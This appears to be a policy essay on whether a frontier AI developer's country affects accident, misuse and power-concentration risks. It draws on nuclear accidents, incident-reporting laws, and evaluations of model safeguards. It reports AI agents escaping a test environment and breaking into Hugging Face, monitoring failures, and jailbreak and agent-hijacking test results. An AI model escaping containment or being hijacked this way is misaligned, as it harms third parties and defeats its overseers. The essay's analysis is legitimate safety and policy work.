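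Shih's argument therefore implies that China has more power to stop an AI project, while the reply is that the United States and its allies are better able to tell when to stop one. The reply currently has better support, from published research, outside testing and company policies. The claim that the party would halt a leading AI project over a loss of control is still an inference from how it has treated other threats.

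AISI could easily collect some of the missing evidence by running its 100 scenarios on the newest Chinese models. It would not need the companies' permission to test open-weight models. It would have to compare models of similar capability and check how often each one identified the scenario as a possible test. If several Chinese companies' models attacked outsiders more often than equally capable models from several American companies, that would be good evidence of a difference between countries. If the rates varied more within each country than between the two, it would make more sense to judge developers individually.

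Evidence about halts will take longer to appear, because it has to come from decisions that require a sacrifice. Shih's case would be much stronger if Beijing delayed a leading model because tests had shown it deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown, rather than because of its political answers. The case for American developers would be stronger if one of them held back its best model on similar evidence while a rival was close behind.

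## Accidents: safety practice, secrecy and political systems

A mistake that nobody catches in time can cause an accident, even if the AI has no aims of its own. Someone may still notice the mistake later, report it, limit the damage and stop it from happening again. The company controls some of these steps, while others depend on the political system around it.

### Whether complex systems fail whoever runs them

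The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. He called these technologies complex, because their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, because one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Small failures then combine faster than anyone can understand them. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

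Perrow also thought that no organisation could be set up to handle both complexity and tight coupling, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement and tight coupling requires strict central rules.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) recounts how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid, and identified habits shared by "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous systems with few accidents. On one American carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that such organisations escape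 Perrow's dilemma by leaving decisions to people on the spot while training everyone in the same goals and the same attention to safety.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself distinguished normal accidents from disasters that better management would have prevented. But high-reliability organisations mostly run familiar technology and rehearse the same operations for years, whereas a frontier AI developer gets a new and poorly understood system every few months. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that AI companies need to go beyond the best practices of such organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also warns against treating safety culture as a component that can be added to a system.

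AI development looks complex in Perrow's sense because many agents share tools, passwords and networks. The developer partly determines how tightly coupled it is. Agents act faster than people can follow, but a company can keep them off the internet or make them wait for approval. Under Perrow's theory, then, who the developer is can matter somewhat, though less if competition pushes every company to remove these restrictions.

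### Errors and missed warnings

Two nuclear accidents, one in a democracy and one in a dictatorship, began in similar ways. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, a crew ran a delayed test with several protections switched off. When they tried to shut down the reactor, a design flaw made its power surge instead, and the reactor exploded.

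Engineers in both countries had seen the danger before the accidents. The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Soviet engineers had observed the Chernobyl design flaw during tests in Lithuania in 1983, but the Chernobyl crew did not know how dangerous it was. Secrecy made the Soviet failure worse, but a private company in a free country had also failed to pass on a warning.

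Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find common mechanisms behind Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI developers face them too. "Normalization of deviance" means coming to accept a warning sign because no disaster has followed it yet. NASA, for example, kept flying shuttles whose seals had shown damage on earlier flights, until a seal failed in January 1986 and killed *Challenger*'s crew of seven. The paper warns that an organisation can complete every required safety process and still produce a catastrophe.

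OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026, when about 700 of its AI agents got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents' behavior was misalignment, but the weak containment and monitoring were human mistakes. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that the executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

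So the company could have had better monitoring, which could have caught the problem early. At these first two stages, the company's habits seem to matter most. The political system matters indirectly, for example through inspectors or lawsuits that make carelessness expensive.

### Reporting the accident and protecting people

The claim that autocracies handle accidents worse is more convincing for how they respond to accidents than for how well they prevent them. On 2 April 1979, five days after Three Mile Island, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed in 1994 that most of the victims had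 been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

At Three Mile Island, the plant's owner at first played down the accident too, but reporters and state and federal officials soon questioned its account. On the third day, the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave. Moscow, by contrast, announced the Chernobyl accident only on the third day, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

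Democracies also hide accidents, especially military ones. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the inquiry's full report because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public could not read it until 1988, so the British concealment lasted longer than the Soviet one at Sverdlovsk.

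But the British government hid the causes of the Windscale fire rather than the danger. Within days, it banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, because radioactive iodine in milk can cause thyroid cancer. After Chernobyl, Soviet authorities were slow to stop people from drinking contaminated milk, and thousands of those exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. A faster warning would have prevented much of this harm, though not all of it, because Chernobyl released far more radiation than Windscale.

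The political system therefore matters most when outsiders need information to protect themselves. For example, if an AI system were spreading through other companies' networks, those companies would need to know quickly what to look for. Windscale and Sverdlovsk also suggest that a democracy would lose part of its advantage if it made frontier AI a secret military project.

### Learning before the next accident

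After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from mistakes. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union also modified its other reactors of the same type, although its first international report mainly blamed the operators. An open inquiry does not guarantee lasting change. When NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, investigators found many of the same organisational failings that had led to the loss of *Challenger*.

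The value of learning depends on whether harmless incidents come before the catastrophic one. Suppose that a flaw keeps causing incidents until somebody fixes it or it causes a catastrophe. Write p for the chance that any given incident is catastrophic, and f for the chance that a harmless one leads to a fix. The probability P that the flaw ends in catastrophe is then

P = p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − f)]

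If p is 10%, a developer with an 80% chance of fixing the flaw after each harmless incident has a 12% chance of catastrophe, compared with 36% for a developer with only a 20% chance of fixing it. If p is 90%, the figures are 92% and 98%. With these invented numbers, learning from harmless incidents prevents most catastrophes when warnings usually come first, but very few when the first incident is likely to be catastrophic.

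The Hugging Face breach was a useful warning, and OpenAI responded to it. The company let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, tightened its testing environments, and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company even asked California to toughen an AI safety law it had opposed.

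### What the statistics on deaths show

A few famous disasters can't establish a general rule. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn used regressions on data from 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 to see what explained the number of deaths. Democracies had fewer deaths, but income also had a large effect. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Because rich countries are more likely to be democratic, a simple comparison of democracies and autocracies would overstate democracy's effect.

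Thomas Bollyky and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Lancet* in 2019 by following 170 countries from 1980 to 2016. A country's accumulated experience of democracy explained about 18% of the variation over time in its deaths from transport injuries. Countries that became more democratic did not typically become richer at the same time, so income is unlikely to explain the result. This is moderate evidence that democracy reduces accidental deaths. Elections give governments a reason to build safer roads, but it is less clear that they make an AI company test its agents more carefully.

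These studies may understate the difference, because autocracies can hide deaths. Governments that exaggerate their economic growth may also undercount deaths, and the economist Luis Martínez estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. He compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night.

Chinese workplaces are a closer comparison to AI companies. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2015) found that worker death rates at companies with political connections were two to three times those at companies without them. The gap was smaller in provinces where officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion. So safety can vary widely between companies in one country, and an autocracy can improve it when it rewards officials for doing so.

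But targets also give officials a reason to cheat. In 2004, Beijing set each province a yearly maximum for accidental deaths and made it harder for officials to win promotion if their province exceeded it. Fisman and Wang reported in 2017 that an unusual number of provinces recorded deaths just below the limit, which suggests that officials had manipulated the figures. A central government that depends on such reports may be badly informed about the accidents it most wants to prevent.

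### Laws on reporting AI incidents

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report such incidents, but some states have passed their own. China's nearest equivalent is a 2025 regulation on cybersecurity incidents in general, which applies to AI companies as network operators.

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office |
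| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | State government |
| China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of harm | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure | Cyberspace regulators, or the authorities in charge of the infrastructure |

China has the shortest reporting deadline, but its rule covers damage to networks and data. A near miss inside a laboratory might not count, even if it revealed a lot about the next model. California's law, SB 53, is aimed at AI but sets a high threshold. For example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face breach serious enough to require a report. New York's deadline is shorter than California's,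 but this will add little if its officials judge similar incidents the same way.

None of these laws ensures that the public learns of an incident promptly. California keeps companies' reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

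American courts can act where the reporting law does not. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach under a general law against unfair business practices. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and that the attorney general accused the company of failing to provide details of dozens of other incidents. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

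The number of known incidents is a poor measure of which country is safer. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers recent incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. A shorter list for Chinese companies could mean that they had fewer accidents, ran fewer powerful agents or made fewer accidents public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules on reporting accidents are of little use if employees are afraid to mention accidents. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

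OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company also said it agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and would continue to bring in outside evaluators. It has not published details of what they did.

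The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

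Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect information about its models, and employees can break confidentiality rules while doing valuable safety work. But according to the letter, the rules for the investigation were still being written while it was going on, which is a problem whichever account is right. If staff don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator, the cautious ones will say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside evaluators.

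The law offers such employees limited help. SB 53 protects certain staff who report dangers to their managers, California's attorney general or federal authorities. It does not similarly protect staff who talk to journalists or outside evaluators. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law covers.

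Even so, the three researchers could publish their letter. National news organisations covered it within a day, and three weeks later members of Congress sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the firings and its security incidents. Although the American political system did not prevent the firings, it allowed people outside the company to respond to them.

### Whether staff in China could raise the alarm

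A worried engineer at a Chinese AI developer could raise concerns through some official channels. China's workplace safety law, for instance, gives anyone the right to report a serious hazard to the authorities. Warning the public is much riskier. When the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang told colleagues in a private chat group about a new SARS-like illness in December 2019, the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours.

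The early response to Covid-19 also shows how warnings to superiors can fail. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to the national disease control centre. In Wuhan, local officials kept early cases out of it. Such a system works only if everyone involved is willing to pass on bad news, and in China an official who withholds it has less reason to fear that a newspaper will publish it.

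In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used around the world. He told the foundation that maintains it, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly informed the ministry. A Chinese AI developer could conclude that it should tell the government first and foreign companies later, even if an accident was already spreading abroad.

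Beijing's power to halt a project quickly could still help contain an accident if the right officials received an early and honest warning. No public case shows how a leading Chinese developer has handled a serious accident with a frontier model, so this part of the comparison relies on evidence from other fields.

### The size of the identity effect

Who builds the AI probably has a moderate effect on the risk of accidents, and the company matters more than the country. The company decides how to isolate its agents, whether to monitor them and how to treat an employee who brings bad news. Fisman and Wang's results make it plausible that a careless company could have two or three times the accident risk of a careful one under the same government. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it is based on deaths in mines and on building sites, which are very different from AI catastrophes.

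The developer's country affects accident risk mainly through what happens after an error. An American developer has more trouble hiding an accident for long, and people in danger are more likely to hear about it. This advantage is largest for accidents that give some warning and spread slowly enough for outsiders to react. It shrinks if a government classifies the work, or if the first serious accident is already a catastrophe. Perrow's theory implies that some risk remains whoever builds the AI, and nobody knows how large that risk is.

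A government that wants fewer accidents therefore learns something from a developer's nationality, but it would learn more from the company's monitoring, its incident record and what happened to the people who reported incidents. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Without such documents, outsiders have trouble telling a careful company from a careless one, even in a country with a free press.

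## Misuse: outside attackers and the developer's own government

Terrorists and criminals have to get help from a frontier model against its developer's wishes, so whether they succeed depends mostly on the developer's competence and care. Misuse by a state depends mostly on the state's intentions.

### From a capable model to an attack

An outside attacker first needs a model that can help. Developers have limited control over whether their models can, because the skills that make a model good at ordinary programming also make it good at breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use software flaws to attack a system) from start to finish by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*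 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a similar ability within five months of that announcement.

The attacker must then get access to the model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models best at exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with selected security partners for two weeks and then let anyone download it.

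UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up these options for good. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. Open weights also have benefits, as the institute acknowledges. For example, users can keep their data private, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

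Theft can turn a closed model into an open one. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and judges that companies could not yet withstand the most capable states. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is right, the public can get some of a closed American model's abilities by using an open Chinese model.

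An attacker with an unrestricted model still has to carry out the attack. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and attackers rarely reveal which model they used. The model's ability to help attackers is not in much doubt. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its findings on such models, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

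Attackers can choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose, so one company's care may achieve little. Suppose that n developers have models with the same dangerous ability. Write r_i for the chance that developer *i* publishes its weights or loses them to a thief who does. If these chances are independent, the probability that outsiders get at least one unrestricted model is

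U = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_n)

Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers have a 5% chance each and a fifth has a 90% chance because it likes to publish. U is then 92%. Replacing the fifth with a developer as careful as the other four lowers U to 23%. But if two of the five like to publish, replacing one of them only lowers U from 99% to 92%. The identity of one developer therefore matters a great deal only when no other developer is likely to publish a similar model.

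### Government tests of Chinese models

Much of the evidence on Chinese models' safeguards comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Another measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert somebody else's AI agent from its task. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

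CAISI has a stake in the outcome, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". A foreign government's involvement in a later evaluation is therefore useful. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 41 tasks, the model had to write exploits for flaws in the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. Another test required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

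Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting this work. The agencies had switched off the American companies' external filters to see how much the models could do, so these results compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards. The table also includes the test by Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai.

| Tester | What the test measured | Chinese model | American models |
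|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | Safeguards: malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | Safeguards: agents hijacked | DeepSeek R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | Not stated separately |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Safeguards: simulated attempts to bypass them that succeeded | GLM-5.3: 64–100% | Claude models: 0% |
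| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Ability: exploits that let the attacker run any code on the target | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, the average for the most capable models |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Ability: network attacks completed | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best models |

Kimi K3's single success suggests that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company if somebody had already given it a way in. The network it attacked had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

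Other testers confirm that recent Chinese models refuse few requests. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on offensive cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks.

The most favourable results for a Chinese model come from CAISI's own *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose, so an attacker who hid his aims could still get help with hacking. It answered sensitive biology questions less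 often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Overall, Z.ai was clearly doing better than DeepSeek had a year earlier.

These comparisons combine the effects of the developer's country and of publishing the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as a downloader would, without external filters, while the American models had their companies' usual filters. An American open-weight model would have lacked those filters too. A better test of nationality would compare GLM-5.3 with an American open-weight model of similar ability.

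The American group in the 2025 evaluation included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and the group's overall compliance rate after a jailbreak was still only 8%, so DeepSeek's refusal training was probably worse than OpenAI's. Better training would have protected against people who used DeepSeek's models unmodified, but much less against anyone willing to modify the weights.

### How well nationality predicts a developer's conduct

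In late 2026, a company's home country is a fairly good guide to whether outsiders can download its best model. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published the weights of their leading models, while the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. But Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, and Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed.

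The companies' circumstances probably explain some of the pattern. A company that is behind gives up little income by publishing its model, and it gains users and outside improvements. Meta became known for open weights while trying to catch up with OpenAI. Chinese companies also have fewer chips to serve foreign customers, and publishing lets those customers run the model on their own chips. If Moonshot took the lead, it would have more reason to keep its weights secret and charge for access, and an American company that had fallen behind might start publishing.

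Neither government has prevented such releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Beijing let Moonshot publish an even stronger model in November. Z.ai's two-week delay shows some concern about misuse, but it gives defenders very little time.

A company's nationality is a poor predictor of the risk that its model weights will be stolen and misused. Outsiders know little about how well any company protects its weights, and the companies with the best closed models are the most valuable targets. If a Chinese company publishes its weights, anyone can already download them, so its security hardly affects this risk. If it started keeping its weights secret, its security would matter as much as Anthropic's does.

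### How much time closed models buy

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good models in private even earlier, so the true gaps may be longer.

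The 84-day gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo is a rough estimate of how much sooner outsiders get a given ability because Chinese companies publish their models. Without those companies, the best downloadable model would have been about three months less advanced. The estimate is too low if Amazon learned from published Chinese models, and too high if American companies would have published more of their own models without Chinese competition.

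In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models is longer. Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

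The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models for tests they have seen. The gap between the United States and China is a separate measure, since it includes closed Chinese models and excludes open American ones. CAISI put that gap at roughly eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

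A delay of a few months helps more against hackers than against a pandemic. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, especially if they have early use of the closed model that finds them. But in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this call as a sign that the agencies have given up on keeping the strongest hacking tools away from malicious users. Vaccines and hospital capacity usually take much longer to build than software fixes, so a three-month delay would do little to prepare a country for a new disease. Denying chips to Chinese companies could lengthen the delay, but that depends on how the companies respond.

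### From biological advice to a weapon

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but the attacker needs laboratory skill as well as information. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had plenty of money and trained scientists. But when its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, largely because they used a strain meant for animal vaccines.

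In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could supply the missing skill. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work needed to make a virus. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

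The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). So few people finished the core set that the experiment could have missed a real effect.

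Developers have become more worried since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. If downloadable models trail by about three months in biology, as they do in general, one comparable to Opus 5.5 could appear around the end of 2026.

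Removing texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data gives some protection even after the developer publishes the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with fairly small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after a good deal of further training on it, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. An attacker could still give such a model the missing documents to read. Any developer that publishes weights, in China or elsewhere, could take this precaution.

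### Misuse by the developer's own government

Refusals and filters offer little protection against a government that can order the company to remove them. How such a government would use a frontier model depends on its aims and on what might restrain it. Past cyberattacks and weapons programmes give some idea, although few of them involved AI.

Democracies and dictatorships have both attacked foreign computers. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread to many other computers but did them little damage, because its makers had designed it to sabotage one type of equipment. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program aimed at Ukraine that also disabled hospitals, factories and shipping terminals around the world. The White House put the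 damage at about $10 billion. The contrast suggests that an attack can be much more severe when the government behind it is willing to harm bystanders.

Even so, a government that is careful in its own attacks may still fail to keep its tools safe. NotPetya relied partly on an exploit that had been taken from the US National Security Agency and published by an anonymous group in April 2017. The agency had reportedly kept the underlying flaw secret for more than five years. North Korea used the same exploit in the WannaCry attack, which led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A government that used a frontier model to collect undisclosed flaws would run the same risk on a larger scale.

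States can also misuse models that other countries' companies have built. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, which China denied. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic then banned the accounts and alerted the victims.

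Claude's American origin did not prevent the attacks, but it probably made them easier to detect. If the hackers had used an equally good model from a Chinese company, their activity might have gone unreported. States can also avoid a provider's scrutiny by running open-weight models themselves. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Meta's Llama to build a military intelligence tool. A government without a domestic frontier developer can therefore use a foreign service, whose provider may catch it, or a downloaded model, which is some months behind the frontier. With a domestic frontier developer, it would face neither constraint.

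A developer that objects to some uses of its AI can restrain its government to some extent. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said required human responsibility for the use of force. An American company can refuse publicly and go to court over the consequences, but the government can look for another supplier. In China, a 2017 law requires companies to support state intelligence work, and no leading Chinese AI company is known to have made a comparable refusal.

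The history of biological weapons gives more reason to care about the government behind a developer. The United States began making them during the Second World War, and President Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. The US State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, and has raised concerns about Chinese military research. Russia and China deny breaking the treaty.

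State programmes already have the laboratories and experienced staff that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked, so a model that is of little use to a beginner might be valuable to them, especially if it could help design something new. But victims can retaliate against a state's territory and leaders, which is one reason governments have rarely used biological weapons since 1945. The identity effect for state misuse could be large, but it depends on judgements about particular governments. For example, an Iranian who remembers Stuxnet may fear an American lead more than a Chinese one.

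### A fear that dictatorships share

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the best-known supporters of denying chips to China, and he doubts that most kinds of international cooperation on AI would work. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he makes a partial exception for biological weapons, arguing that even dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism. This is persuasive because a contagious disease released in Europe could reach China within days, and a ruling party that puts stability first would have strong reasons to prevent that.

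If Amodei is right, rival governments could cooperate against outsiders without trusting each other much. An agreement not to publish models that give terrorists serious help with biological weapons would protect people in every country that signed it. Other countries could check whether companies complied, because publishing weights is a public act. A promise not to use AI in a state's own weapons programme would be much harder to verify. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union hid its violation for about two decades.

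So far, this shared interest has not produced much restraint. Washington and Beijing both still let companies publish powerful models, and GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. Officials may think that the models now downloadable are not dangerous enough to justify a ban. Hong and colleagues' results support that view for the models of mid-2025. Repeating their trial with the best open-weight models of late 2026 would give both governments common evidence on whether it still holds.

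## Power concentration: when the developer or its government is the danger

In power concentration, the AI does what its controller wants, and the danger comes from what that person wants. The same obedient model could help one president run a government and another shut down the courts. As long as the AI stays under human control, the developer's identity therefore affects this risk more directly than it affects misalignment and accidents, which happen against the developer's wishes.

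The controller could be the company that trains the model, since it decides how the model behaves and uses it first. It could also be the company's government, which can buy the model or give the company orders. Many politicians and executives would like more power, but laws, rivals and their own subordinates get in the way. The main worry is that AI could weaken these obstacles.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

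Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. In Peru in 1992, the army backed President Alberto Fujimori when he closed Congress, and he ruled for eight more years.

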